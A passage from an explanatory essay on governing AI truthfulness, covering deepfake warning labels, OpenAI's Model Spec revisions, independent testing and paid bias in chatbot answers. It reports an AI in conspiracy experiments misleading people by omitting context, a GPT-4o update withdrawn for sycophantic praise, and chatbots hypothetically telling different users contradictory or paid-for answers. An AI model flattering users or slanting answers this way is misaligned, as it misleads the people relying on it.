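This may be reasonable, because a reader can judge an argument's reasons without knowing who wrote it. Authorship matters more for a video, which people take as evidence that something happened. Yet *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) found that a fake video of someone confessing to a crime still influenced judgements of that person's guilt after viewers were warned it was fake, even among people who believed the warning.

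Labels can also change how people judge content that doesn't have them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the unlabelled false ones as more accurate. AI labels might have a similar effect if people come to assume that an unlabelled video is real. The risk would be greatest while honest companies label their output and propagandists use open models that don't add labels.

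These experiments measured belief in single messages. Labels may be more useful to journalists, platforms and researchers, who can use them to trace a fake to its source or measure how much AI content is circulating.

### OpenAI's published rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes faithfulness as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits set by the company and subject to human oversight, and a person's instructions are normally the clearest sign of what they value.

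The 2025 versions spelled out honesty in more detail than any of the three governments has. By default, a model should not make statements it believes to be false, or deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. It should express uncertainty where appropriate, avoid flattery, and not pursue its own agenda. The rule about withholding matters because the AI in the conspiracy experiments misled people by stating accurate facts and leaving out context, which a rule against false statements alone wouldn't prevent.

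Publishing such rules makes a company's conduct easier to check. If a model flatters its users and the company has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the flattery is a fault or a choice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, so critics could hold the company to its own standard. Researchers can also test whether a model follows a rule. For example, they can show it the same business plan twice, once with a user criticising the plan and once with a user praising it, and see whether its assessment changes to suit each user. When a company rewrites its rules, people can compare the versions.

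The October revision may make some of these tests harder. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but reasonable people can disagree more easily about whether an answer showed "care" than about whether a model changed its assessment to please someone. Being faithful to what people want can also conflict with honesty when they want reassurance.

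No government chose these rules, so they carry less risk of state censorship. But OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and its staff decide what counts as an objective answer for all of them. The company can change the document whenever it likes, and nobody can fine it for a breach. The document also describes the company's aims, so only tests can show how closely its models meet them.

### Independent tests and paid bias

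The independent evaluators that Finnveden wants would have to decide what is true to run some of their tests, such as counting false statements. But they wouldn't need to know which answer is right to show that a chatbot tells conservatives one thing and socialists the opposite. In his essay for Forethought, he suggested that the law might forbid such systematic contradictions. He was more doubtful about banning blatant falsehoods. Such a ban could be good if judges applied it reasonably and only to extreme cases, but very bad if it became a political tool.

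Some independent testing already takes place. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested four assistants on the news, and Oumi tested Google's summaries. AI companies also publish their own accuracy scores. But these tests use different methods, and few are repeated often enough to show whether a particular product is improving. None of the American, European or Chinese rules requires a chatbot to pass an independent truthfulness test before people can use it.

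Finnveden also wants to stop organisations from paying AI companies to make AI systems more favourable to the payer. A drug company could, for example, pay a developer to have its chatbot mention the company's painkiller first and the drug's side effects last. Every sentence could be true, and users would have no reason to suspect anything. His earlier list of ideas included requiring AI paid for by political campaigns to cite a source for every claim and take the same positions with different voters.

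None of the three governments has adopted a general ban on paid bias in AI answers, but existing law covers some of the problem. For example, EU consumer law requires search services to disclose when a company has paid for a higher ranking. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it voluntarily promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence the answers.

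Outsiders can partly test that promise by asking a chatbot the same questions before and after a company starts to advertise, or in places where it doesn't. But models change for many other reasons, so a regulator with access to the contracts and training instructions could reach a firmer conclusion. It would only have to establish whether money had changed the answer, not which painkiller is best. A ban would not stop companies from filling the web with flattering pages for chatbots to find, since they wouldn't be paying the developer.
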